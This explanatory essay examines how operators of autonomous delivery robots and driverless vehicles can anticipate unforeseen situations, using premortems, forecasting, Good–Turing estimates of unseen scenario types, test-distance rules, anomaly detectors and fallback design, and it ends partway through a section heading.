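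Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, tested whether plans work better after a premortem. In the first experiment, 52 army cadets completed six field exercises in teams under time pressure. They used a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military plan review for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach and took no longer. *Premortem light* (2016) reports similar results from 48 cadets, but it appears to be an earlier account of the same trial rather than a replication.

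In Peabody's second experiment, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a premortem or by imagining the worst case. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced, although the reasons fell into different categories. In a third experiment, with 82 people and a more complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons than the worst-case method. The benefit over other structured methods may therefore depend on the plan. An operator that already asks its staff to imagine the worst case might gain some variety from a premortem, but not necessarily more reasons.

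A premortem can also distort the reasons people give for failure. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all, who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their overconfidence, but they blamed more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as weather and luck. They were no more likely than others to act to improve their results. The participants were predicting their individual success, so a professional team may behave differently. The delivery company could still guard against this by asking for at least as many reasons that begin with "we" as reasons that involve pedestrians or rain.

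The Energy Facility Contractors Group, an association of companies that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems done as part of routine work at the Savannah River nuclear site. The group's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* reports that a session took about three hours and produced 32 risks on average. Of the 425 risks that project teams entered in their registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and the rest from later reviews.

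The 74% figure is weaker evidence of completeness than it seems. Premortems came first, so they were credited with every risk that any method would have found. The later reviews found 112 more risks, with a similar mix of serious and minor ones, and the total omits any risks that both missed. The contractors also had no comparison group, so their conclusion that premortems are far more efficient than other techniques rests mainly on their own experience.

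One of Klein's examples suggests that a premortem is most useful for bringing out problems that team members already know about but have not mentioned. In a military software project, a team member who had said nothing until then used the premortem to point out that the programs would not run efficiently on the laptops people used in the field. A premortem that included Uber's supervisors, some of whom had encountered jaywalkers, might likewise have exposed the gap in the software before the Tempe crash, but it could not have supplied knowledge that no participant had.

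### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting helps with the second task, judging how likely the listed events are. Much of the best evidence comes from a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. More than 25,000 people made over a million predictions on questions such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. The Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

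A forecast in such a tournament is a probability, so the organisers can score it once they know the outcome. One standard measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

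Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, report the project's results as improvements over random guessing. Untrained volunteers were 36% more accurate than chance. An hour of training on probability and common biases raised this to 41%, and working in teams raised it to 44%. Elite teams of the best forecasters from earlier rounds reached 66%. These "superforecasters" were often generalists. The project's forecasters also outperformed professional intelligence analysts.

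All of these people answered questions that somebody else had written, and their scores measure only how well they answered those questions. Suppose the delivery company writes 20 yes-or-no questions about its first winter, and its forecasters average an excellent 0.05. In January a water main bursts, the street freezes over and twelve robots get stuck. If none of the 20 questions covered that, the forecasters' score is still 0.05. They may also be good at thinking of events the questions missed, but the score isn't evidence of that.

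The company could cover some of the missing events by adding a catch-all question, such as "Will something we have not listed strand more than ten robots before April?" The fault-tree experiments showed that people tend to give such categories too little weight. But the forecasters would learn each season whether they had made this mistake, and Schoemaker and Tetlock consider prompt feedback essential to improvement.

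They also recommend exploring a question from several angles before settling on an estimate. In one of Schoemaker's experiments, MBA students forecast how many gold medals the United States would win at the next summer Olympics relative to another country. Some students first listed reasons the result might be higher or lower than in the past, such as boycotts, terrorism and illness. Their ranges were wider than the other students', often by more than half. Listing reasons takes much less time than writing four narratives, so a team could do it before every important forecast.

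### Tetlock and Taleb on extreme events

Schoemaker and Tetlock advise companies to concentrate training on questions where some data exist but judgement still matters. They see little advantage in working on problems that are too hard, such as predicting when the next game-changing technology will appear.

Taleb's more basic objection is that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out how much damage an event does, and in some fields a single event can do more damage than all the earlier ones combined. He and Tetlock set out the distinction between predicting whether an event will happen and estimating its effects in a 2013 paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*.

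For example, suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of two cities a 10% chance that more than five robots will be stranded at once this year. In the first city, such events always strand about eight robots. In the second, nine in ten strand about eight, but one in ten is a software error that stops the whole fleet of 400, so the average event strands 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 400 ≈ 47 robots. The forecast is equally good in both cities, but a company that plans for eight stranded robots will be badly unprepared for the software error in the second.

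Taleb concludes that people should put less effort into predicting extreme events and more into limiting the harm they do. Tetlock and his colleagues replied in 2022 that forecasting tournaments were never meant to estimate the most extreme risks, and that better probabilities and better protection are compatible. For an operator, the two positions mostly apply to different decisions. Good probabilities help the delivery company decide whether it needs an extra supervisor on Saturdays. Sending new software to 20 robots at a time limits the damage from an error in it, even one nobody predicted.

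Even skilled forecasters can misjudge a listed event when technology changes quickly. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, participants estimated when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median specialist said 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. This is only one question in an unusually fast field, but it suggests that an operator should be wary of relying on forecasters' general record in predicting how soon rival robots or new kinds of vehicle will become common on pavements.

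### Applying the methods to a robot service

None of these experiments involved the deployment of an autonomous system. The torpedo study comes closest, because its teams looked for ways a change to a machine could go wrong. Its result probably applies best to similar decisions, such as whether to fit the robots with a new sensor. Training in forecasting should help the company predict events that happen often and are easy to count, such as calls for help, because the company would soon find out how accurate its forecasts were. The training is much less useful for predicting a fatal collision that might happen once in ten years.

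The experiments on scenario planning are further from an operator's work. They concerned ports, house prices and epidemics, and measured opinions rather than what happened afterwards. They give some reason to use narratives when a company chooses its depots and contracts, but almost no reason to expect that narratives will reveal how a robot could fail at a kerb.

The trials also don't show whether any of these methods reduces the number of surprises after launch. A company expanding to many cities could find out with little effort. Before each launch, one team would hold a premortem on the plan and another would brainstorm for the same amount of time, with each team listing the problems it foresaw. Six months later, someone who didn't know which team wrote which list would check how many of the city's surprises appeared on each.

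## Estimating how many situations remain unseen

Once the robots are in use, even in a small trial, the operator has a log of the situations they meet. Statistical methods can use that log to estimate how much the robots have not met yet. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on how the operator sorts situations into types and on whether future months resemble past ones.

### Types that appear only once

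In the earlier coverage example, the delivery company's robots met 10,000 situations of 200 types in a month. Suppose 60 of those types appeared only once. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next situation will be of a new type by dividing the number of types that appeared once by the number of observations. Here that is 60 / 10,000, or 0.6%.

This works because the next encounter is about as likely to be of a new type as one picked at random from the log and compared with the other 9,999. The picked encounter would be new only if its type appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 60 encounters in 10,000.

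The algebra gives the same answer. A type with probability p fails to appear in n independent observations with probability (1 − p)^n. Summing p(1 − p)^n over all types gives the expected value of what *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the missing mass, the total probability of the unseen types. A type appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), and summing this over all types gives the expected number that appear once. Dividing that number by n leaves the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 observations instead of n. With 10,000 observations, the difference is negligible.

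I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). It works with any distribution but needs a fair amount of data. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that with n observations the average squared error is at worst about 0.61/n, which means a typical error of up to 8 percentage points with 100 observations and 0.8 with 10,000. The worst case arises when a large share remains unseen. With only 60 types appearing once in 10,000 observations, chance would probably move the estimate by no more than about 0.2 points.

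The company should therefore expect about 60 of next month's 10,000 encounters, or two a day, to be of types missing from this month's log. It may have foreseen some of these in its hazard analysis, and the robots will handle many of the others safely. But even a small share of unfamiliar encounters can cause most of the errors. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy in well-represented situations and its accuracy in the rest, each weighted by how often those situations occur. If the robots respond correctly to 99.9% of familiar encounters but only half of unfamiliar ones, they will make about 10 errors in the 9,940 familiar encounters and 30 in the 60 unfamiliar ones.

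### What a clean record can show

Good–Turing covers all unseen types together. An operator may also want an upper limit on the probability of one event that has not happened yet, such as a robot hitting a pedestrian. If the event has probability p in each of N independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", if robots make 10,000 road crossings without a collision, the 95% upper limit is about 3 collisions per 10,000 crossings. The robots may be much safer than that, but 10,000 crossings are too few to show it.

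The event can be as broad as "any collision", in which case the limit includes collisions in situations that nobody has listed. This makes the rule useful for the unknown unsafe scenarios in ISO 21448. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* works through the standard's example, an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason. Engineers take the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions as the highest acceptable rate of false braking, and divide 3 by it to get the distance the cars must drive without braking falsely.

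If the acceptable rate were one false braking per million kilometres, the cars would need to drive about three million kilometres without any. If one occurred, the engineers couldn't make up for it by driving further, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass. They could decide in advance to allow one, but the cars would then need to drive about 4.7 million kilometres.

Testing for rarer events requires driving impractical distances. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, suggested testing for three to ten times the average distance between critical mishaps. If one mishap occurs per 100 million miles, the upper figure is a billion miles, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

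The validation study reviews ten ways to reduce the driving required. One is to break the dangerous event into steps. Suppose a false braking always starts with the software wrongly predicting a collision, and one wrong prediction in 100 leads to braking. One false braking per million kilometres then corresponds to one wrong prediction per 10,000 kilometres, which engineers can measure much sooner. If they estimate both the rate of wrong predictions and the share that lead to braking with 97.5% confidence, the combined estimate has at least 95% confidence.

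The "one in 100" needs separate evidence, though, and recordings from an older system help only if their wrong predictions resemble the new system's. The calculation also leaves out false braking that starts in any other way, so it loses part of the plain distance test's appeal. The study found that all ten approaches had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace field testing.

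### Collecting every type

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, wanted a rule for when a developer can stop collecting driving data. They used the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many football stickers a collector has to buy, one random sticker at a time, to get every player. In their version, the stickers are types of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in.

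The developer sorts its recorded scenarios into types and calculates how common each type is. It then adds one hypothetical unseen type, chooses a frequency for it, and scales the other frequencies down so that the total stays at 100%. A computer draws scenarios at random until every type has appeared, including the hypothetical one, and repeats this many times. The developer then finds the number of scenarios that was enough in, say, 95% of the runs. If it has already recorded more than that without finding a new type, it can stop collecting.

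Hauer and colleagues tried this with four lists of types. Three of the lists gave similar results:

| Frequency of the hypothetical type | Scenarios needed for 95% | Scenarios needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,000 to 334,000 | 461,000 to 513,000 |

The values in the 95% column are close to those given by the rule of three because the hypothetical type is the rarest on these lists, and the others have nearly always appeared by the time it does. But the fourth list already included 15 types with frequencies between 1 and 5 in 10,000. It required about 46,000 scenarios even when the hypothetical type had a frequency of 1 in 1,000, because those rarer types also had to appear.

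In one worked example, a developer has recorded 50,000 scenarios of 45 types and needs 46,561 for a 99% chance of seeing a hypothetical type that occurs once in 10,000 scenarios. Hauer and colleagues conclude that, with 99% probability, no undiscovered type is that common. Strictly, the calculation shows that if such a type existed, this much data would have revealed it 99% of the time, which is a slightly different claim.

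The difference matters when several types are missing. Suppose the streets have 100 undiscovered types, each occurring in 1 of every 10,000 scenarios on average. After 30,000 scenarios, each type would have about a 5% chance of still being unseen, so the developer would miss five on average. The developer would need about 76,000 scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing all 100. The simulation adds only one hypothetical type, so its data requirement is too low for a developer who suspects that many are missing.

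Three of the four lists were invented, and the other had only six types, based on American driving data. Hauer and colleagues also point out that it is hard to choose a suitable frequency for the hypothetical type in advance. At the delivery company's 10,000 encounters a month, a type with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 would come up about once every ten months. That may be acceptable if the robot blocks a doorway but not if it injures someone.

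### Ten kinds of surprise or ten thousand

Two fleets can have the same rate of surprises but very different prospects. Suppose each meets one surprise per 1,000 miles, but the first fleet's surprises are of ten types and the second's are of 10,000 types.

| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each type occurs | Once per 10,000 miles | Once per 10 million miles |
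| Surprises removed by fixing ten types | 100% | 0.1% |
| Distance between surprises after those fixes | No more surprises | 1,001 miles |

The second fleet faces a heavy-tailed distribution of situations. Even if its engineers find the cause of every surprise and fix it perfectly, passengers will notice no improvement. After 30 million miles, about 5% of the situation types would still be unseen.

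Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) considers vehicles that meet an unsafe surprise every million miles. If there are 100 types of surprise, a billion miles of testing will reveal each type about ten times. If there are 100,000 types, the same testing will reveal about 1% of them, and fixing those will extend the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The paper concludes that developers might never reach acceptable safety by driving, waiting for failures and fixing them one at a time. Vehicles would also need to handle new situations in general.

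An operator can find out fairly quickly which of the two fleets its own is like by applying Good–Turing to the surprises alone, which estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type. After 100,000 miles, each fleet has had about 100 surprises. In the first, each type has appeared about ten times and probably none has appeared just once, so the estimate is zero. In the second, about 99 of the 100 surprises are the only ones of their type, so the estimate is 99%. The second operator already knows that fixing the types one by one won't help much, though it still can't tell whether there are 10,000 types or a million, because either number would produce almost no repeats in 100 surprises.

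A real fleet could easily face a mixture of common and rare surprises. Suppose half the surprises come from ten common types and the other half from 10,000 rare ones. Fixing the common types doubles the average distance between surprises, from 1,000 miles to 2,000. Fixing ten of the rare types then removes only 0.1% of the remaining surprises. An operator that fixed ten types a year and extrapolated from its first year's progress would badly overestimate its progress in the second.

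General improvements, such as stopping for any solid object, do better. An improvement that handled 1,000 of the second fleet's situation types would remove 10% of that fleet's surprises.

### Evidence from real driving

In 2018, Koopman proposed a "heavy tail distribution" on a slide, with a question mark after the phrase. More recently, Koopman wrote in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that developers should expect a heavy tail. Much of the argument concerns new combinations of ordinary things. For example, a car at a fixed stop sign should stop and then go once the way is clear, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. The huge number of such combinations is a good reason to expect many types of situation, but it does not measure how often they occur.

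Existing studies measure something slightly different from the number of unseen situations. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found heavy tails in several datasets of human and automated driving. It studied how driving behaviour varies, including rare extremes. This is little help in estimating the number of different situations, because a fleet could meet extreme versions of only ten types.

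*WOD-E2E* (2025) is a collection of difficult driving scenes from the driverless taxi company Waymo. An automated search of 6,391,012 miles of driving picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, that met the criteria for rare and challenging scenarios. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of all the miles searched. That is the combined share of all the scenarios kept, which could belong to a few types or to thousands.

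Collections of rare scenes are also unsuitable for Good–Turing, because their makers choose which scenes to include. *nuReasoning* (2026) contains 20,000 video clips of unusual driving. Software screened the candidates, and experts confirmed about 82% of those that passed. *nuReasoning* warns that its mix of scenes does not reflect how often each type occurs on the road. If the makers prefer variety, they will include more types that appear only once, and the estimate of what remains unseen will be too high.

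None of these works counts how often a fleet's surprises repeat, which would be the most direct evidence. Driving probably has a heavy tail because a street can produce so many combinations, but its weight also depends on the vehicle. Software that generalises well may handle thousands of unlisted combinations correctly, so they cause no unsafe surprises. The same streets could therefore present a much heavier tail of dangerous surprises to one company's vehicles than to another's.

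### Deciding what counts as one type

Like coverage, all of these estimates depend on how finely the company divides situations into types, even when the log is the same. If the company puts every encounter under "robot meets something", it has one type, and the estimated chance of a new one is zero. If it treats every combination of speed, light and distance as a separate type, nearly every encounter is new, and the estimate approaches 100%.

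In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) measured this effect using drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenarios into categories, repeating this with different numbers of categories. They then used Hauer and colleagues' method to calculate how many scenarios they would need for 95% confidence.

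| Categories | Needed for a new type at 1 in 1,000 | Needed at 1 in 10,000 | Needed at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

With 64 categories, the 9,841 scenarios are more than enough to rule out a missing type at 1 in 1,000. With 128, they are a third of what the method requires. Roßberg and colleagues think this contradicts the earlier finding that the number of types makes no difference. But the two results are fairly consistent, because Hauer and colleagues' fourth list also needed far more data once it included rare types. If the rarest of the 128 categories appeared once in the 9,841 scenarios, the rule of three would give 3 × 9,841, or about 29,500, close to the figure in the table.

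The exact numbers are uncertain. The method needed trillions of simulation runs, but the researchers could run only 100,000, so the estimate of 29,986 has a standard deviation of about 5,600. They also balanced the data to include similar numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and cars staying in lane, so the categories' frequencies differ from those in normal motorway traffic.

Roßberg and colleagues found no good way to choose the number of categories. Using more categories made the scenarios within each one more alike, but did not improve predictions of whether a car would change lanes. The network also assigns every scenario to the nearest of a fixed number of categories. Once trained, it would put a car driving the wrong way in the most similar existing category, so the results would not show a new type of scenario.

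Pal and colleagues report a similar effect in recordings of two people wearing motion sensors. They sorted the same 1,533 recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 states that also accounted for the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 that included how vigorous the movement was. The share of recordings in poorly represented states rose with each finer sorting.

The paper's main result is that, with fine enough categories, about 95% of the probability lies in states with fewer than five examples, both in motion data and in 275 hospital admissions. But the paper calculates each state's probability by dividing its count by the total, so a state with no examples gets a probability of zero. The 95% therefore describes how thinly the existing data are spread over the categories. It is not a Good–Turing estimate of what is missing, although the paper presents it as one.

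An operator can count two situations as the same type if the same fix would handle both. Wheelchairs and prams could share a type if the robot detects both and only has to wait, but a sheet of glass needs its own if the robot can't detect it. The operator should settle the definition before looking at the results, since otherwise it could get almost any estimate by merging or splitting types. It could also report the estimate for both a coarse list and a fine one. If both estimates are low, that result probably doesn't depend much on how the types were chosen.

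### Automatic sorting

A large fleet records far more driving data than people can sort by hand. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) examines whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all the relevant aspects of an operational design domain. Its method describes scenarios with tags, and Roßberg and colleagues object that it can't detect a scenario the tags don't describe.

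In *SCOUT*, Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) automate the labelling of scenes. They used 90,000 scenes from the fleet of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and a list of 68 kinds of traffic conflict from a study of human drivers. They trained a large image-and-text model to label the scenes, then trained a smaller program to reproduce those labels from data the vehicle's software had already computed. The smaller program took 7.3 seconds per scene, compared with 69.4 seconds for the large model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

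The small program scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed conflicts and false alarms, and the large model scored 0.84. The paper describes the reference labels as human, but a mostly automated tool produced them, so the scores measure agreement with that tool more than with people. An operator could use such a program to learn that its fleet has hardly ever met a head-on conflict, but not to discover a kind of conflict beyond the 68 already defined.

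Labelling errors can also distort the Good–Turing estimate, because it depends on a small number of rare types. If a program wrongly assigns 20 of the delivery company's 10,000 encounters to 20 different types that never occurred, the number of types that appear once rises from 60 to 80, and the estimate rises from 0.6% to 0.8%. Labelling new situations as familiar types lowers the estimate. The company can reduce both errors with little work by having a person check the 60 encounters whose types appear only once, along with a random sample of the rest.

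### Surprises that arrive together

The formulas treat each encounter as an independent draw, but robots working on the same streets on the same day meet many of the same things. If builders pour wet concrete outside a station one morning, 20 robots may meet it before lunch. Wet concrete then appears in the log 20 times, so it doesn't count as a type that appeared once, even though all 20 encounters came from one event. Events like this make the estimate of what remains unseen too low.

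Counting the days on which each type appeared can improve the estimate. Suppose that, besides the 60 types that appeared once, another 25 appeared several times but only on a single day. A day picked at random from the month's 30 would then contain, on average, 85 / 30, or about 2.8, types that appeared on no other day. The company should therefore expect nearly three new types tomorrow instead of two.

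Shared conditions weaken the rule of three even more. If the robots made 10,000 crossings in ten days, the company has 10,000 trials of ordinary crossings but only ten of anything that affects the whole city for a day, such as a storm or a power cut. After ten days without a storm, the 95% upper limit on the chance of one is about 26% per day. Koopman says companies should plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they have been through one. Adding more vehicles in the same city increases the number of trips but gives little more information about such events.

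### When the streets or the software change

A log from May to September contains no snow, and no formula can infer snowy situations from summer data. Hauer and colleagues similarly warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios typical of mountains. After its first full year, an operator has data from only one winter, so it knows very little about how much winters differ.

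Koopman (2025) argues in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. In the same discussion, Lorenzo Strigini notes that inferring safety from accident-free driving assumes that neither the system nor its use has changed.

A software update changes how the robot responds, so it weakens an upper limit on collisions. If the company updates its software every week and counts only the 2,500 crossings since the last update, the rule of three gives a limit of 12 collisions per 10,000 crossings instead of 3. But an update doesn't change how often people leave scooters on the pavement, so a Good–Turing estimate of the situations on the street remains mostly valid, as long as the robots keep to the same routes and hours.

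Discarding all earlier evidence after a minor update is probably too strict, since most of the software's behaviour may be unchanged. But the company would need to show this, for example by replaying old recordings through the new version. It can also test the Good–Turing estimate by predicting how many encounters with new types it will have in the next month and then counting them. If it expected about 60 and had 200, either the streets have changed or the encounters were not independent.

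### How companies decide they have enough

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees described ways to find more scenarios, such as combining road data with AI-generated scenarios, but reported no established way to tell when coverage is sufficient.

The companies combine several criteria. Some release their systems in stages, with a mileage target for each. Two interviewees described waiting for "data saturation", which means collecting enough driving data and checking that the vehicle keeps behaving as expected as the mileage grows. One of them said it was hard to know how much road testing is enough to call a system mature. Two interviewees said they rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear, and two mentioned limits on time and resources.

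The researchers recruited seven of the nine participants through their own contacts, and each company had only one representative, so other firms, or other departments of the same firms, may have better methods. Still, the answers agree with the concerns about completeness that practitioners at one car manufacturer raised in the earlier study of end-to-end driving systems.

Mileage alone is a poor criterion, because a million miles on the same motorway may add fewer types of situation than a thousand miles in a new city. Saturation is closer to what an operator needs, and Good–Turing can estimate it. For instance, the delivery company could stay out of a new district until it expects less than one new type a day in the current one, counting by day and using a list of types fixed beforehand. It would still have to choose that threshold by judging how much harm an unfamiliar situation could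 do, and it would need a separate log for the new district.

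## Recognising an unforeseen situation in operation and falling back

An operator's list of anticipated situations will always be incomplete, so the operator also has to prepare for situations that are not on it. The system or a supervisor has to notice that something is outside the plan and choose a fallback, which is what the system does when it cannot continue normally. Someone may have to answer a call for help and then decide whether the system resumes or withdraws.

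### Checking the written limits

The simplest monitor compares current conditions with the operational design domain. The delivery robot could check its position against the forty permitted streets, the clock against its hours of service, and a rain gauge against the rain limit. Engineers can test such a monitor easily because each limit is a number or a line on a map.

The thresholds still need thought. Suppose the company lets the robot work in up to 4 millimetres of rain per hour. In a shower that hovers around 4, a single threshold would stop and restart the robot every few minutes, so the robot should resume only when the rate drops to, say, 3. The warning also has to come early. If the robot needs 20 minutes to get back to its station, an alarm at 4 millimetres leaves it in heavy rain for that long, so the company needs a forecast or a lower warning level.

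A robot can measure rain with a sensor, but to detect roadworks it depends on its vision software or the city's list of closures. The monitor also checks only the limits somebody wrote down. Uber's car in Tempe was within every written limit when it killed a pedestrian, so even a perfect monitor of this kind would not have raised an alert.

### Detecting unusual input

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data used to train a learned component. A detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score might be the input's distance from the nearest training examples, or a program's error in predicting the next sensor reading. A lower threshold catches more out-of-distribution inputs but causes more false alarms.

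*UNCOVER* (2024) describes a detector for driving that puts objects outside its usual classes into one extra "unknown" class. The detector then uses depth measurements to remove false alarms, especially for close objects. Depth could show, for instance, that a dark patch on the pavement is a flat shadow, but it would help less with wet concrete, which is also flat.

Because surprises are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. The delivery company's robots meet 10,000 situations a month, of which about 60 are of new types. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the new ones and wrongly flags 1% of the familiar ones. It will miss six surprises and raise 54 correct alarms and about 99 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

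False alarms are more frequent if the detector judges every camera image separately. At ten images a second, a detector that is wrong about one image in a thousand raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Engineers can require several unusual images in a row, but that delays the response. A similar precaution in Uber's software delayed braking by a second in Tempe.

An alarm can also stop while the anomaly continues. *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested a large forecasting model on sensor readings from a water treatment test plant. The error score jumped when an anomaly began and again when it ended, but fell almost to zero in between because the model had adapted to the abnormal readings and predicted them well. An operator using such a detector should keep the alarm on until someone has checked the cause.

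Combining signals may help a system recognise an unforeseen situation. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) merges eight signals into one detector, so a situation that leaves one signal unchanged may still alter another.

### Asking whether a scene makes sense

A vision-language model takes both images and text, so an operator can give it a camera image and a description of the robot's job and ask whether anything in the scene would make the usual behaviour unsafe. This can work even when every object is familiar, as with the construction worker holding the pole of a stop sign. The model may also identify an unusual sight, such as a pedestrian in a carnival costume, as needing no special action. It can output a written description of any problem it finds, which a supervisor can check.

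The large image-and-text model that labelled scenes from Nuro's fleet was slow, taking about 69 seconds per scene. A robot at walking pace would travel nearly 100 metres in that time. Smaller models are faster, but a sensible arrangement is to have a quick detector slow the robot at once, then use the larger model to check whether the alarm matters.

The company can measure the false-alarm rate by running the model on ordinary footage. The miss rate is harder to measure, because the company has to stage surprises and can stage only those its staff have thought of. The model will probably miss a larger share of real surprises than of staged ones.

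### Surprises with normal-looking readings

In some unforeseen situations, each reading looks ordinary and only the relation between readings has changed. If the tube of an insulin pump is blocked, for example, the pump may report a normal dose and the glucose sensor may show a level the patient often has, but the dose no longer lowers the glucose as it used to.

Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, argue that common detectors are badly suited to finding unknown unknowns, which they define as scenarios that arise in use but were absent from development and testing. They attribute these scenarios to changes in a system's dynamics, meaning how its variables affect each other over time. *Surprised by Attention* (2026) similarly notes that detectors based on prediction errors can miss a change in how sensor readings relate to each other when each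 sensor's values remain plausible.

Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks whose training data include ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, and whose test data include both. Their detector, SPIE-AD, splits sensor readings into short windows and finds a small set of equations for each that describes how the variables change. It raises an alarm when the equations' coefficients leave their normal range. Engineers set this range using only normal data, so that it contains a chosen share of normal windows, such as 95%. This lets them set an approximate false-alarm rate in advance, if future normal operation resembles that data, but it does not determine the miss rate.

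Paper Notes' *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, a web summary of the paper, gives F1 scores for six of the benchmarks. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score, and 100 is perfect. The last two columns show the total number of false alarms and misses for every 100 correct detections, calculated from the F1 scores.

| Benchmark | SPIE-AD | Best other method | Errors per 100 correct detections, SPIE-AD | Errors per 100, best other |
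|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone (UAVEMA), synthetic | 96.5 | 36.0 | 7 | 356 |
| Drone (UAVSimG), synthetic | 94.2 | 64.3 | 12 | 111 |
| Aircraft (F8Stuck), synthetic | 92.0 | 80.3 | 17 | 49 |
| Insulin delivery (AIDCartridge), synthetic | 91.5 | 13.8 | 19 | 1,249 |
| Blocked drug-delivery tube, real | 70.0 | 57.9 | 86 | 145 |
| Epileptic seizures, real | 69.0 | 33.1 | 90 | 404 |

SPIE-AD did much worse on real data than on synthetic data, though still better than competing methods. If its errors on the blocked tube were split equally between misses and false alarms, it missed 30% of the cases and 30% of its alarms were false. Paper Notes reports that the method tends to miss some genuine events, so it may have missed more than 30%.

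Other studies had reported much better results for the older methods, and Banerjee and Gupta attribute many of these to generous scoring. Under "point adjustment", a detector that notices a 100-second anomaly only in its last second gets credit for all 100 seconds. Some researchers also set the alarm threshold using the test answers, which an operator would not have. With both advantages, even simple rules that involve no training could match or beat the leading methods. An operator comparing products should therefore ask how soon each alarm came and what data the seller used to set the threshold.

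The paper defines "unknown unknown" more narrowly than people usually do. A fallen kite is missing from the delivery company's plans but also looks unusual, so an ordinary detector has a fair chance of flagging it. The results show only that common detectors miss one important group of surprises. SPIE-AD also needs a system that a few equations can describe, so it suits a motor or a pump better than a street full of people.

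### Choosing a fallback

Detecting an unforeseen situation helps only if the robot can then do something safe. Designers often have the robot stop, because a stationary robot cannot run into anyone. But each fallback rests on its own assumptions. A robot that stops halfway across a road is in the path of cars, and a drone has to land somewhere before its battery runs out.

| Fallback | What it needs | When it fails |
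|---|---|---|
| Stop on the spot | Nobody else needs the space | The robot is on a wheelchair ramp |
| Move to a safe place | Working sensors and free space nearby | Thirty robots head for the same space |
| Ask a supervisor | A mobile signal and a free supervisor | The whole fleet asks at once |
| Return to the station | Enough battery and an open route | The police have closed the street |

The company therefore needs to model each fallback in advance, as it does normal service, and perhaps more carefully, because the robot falls back when conditions are already abnormal. A power cut, for example, can darken the streets, weaken the mobile network and crowd the roads all at once. The company should work out how long each fallback can last and what happens if every robot uses it at the same time. It also needs a rule for when a robot resumes service, such as after a supervisor confirms that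 the cause of the fallback has gone. Otherwise the robot may stop and start repeatedly at the same spot.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the rules for driverless cars set too low a standard for fallbacks. SAE J3016, a widely used classification of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state a vehicle should reach when it can't finish a trip. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith calls for a minimum standard for what counts as one. He considers a car arguably level 3 if it simply pauses in a traffic lane to await remote advice where a human driver would not pause. Level 3 systems rely on a person as their fallback, while level 4 systems have to manage the fallback themselves.

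### How many people it takes to answer

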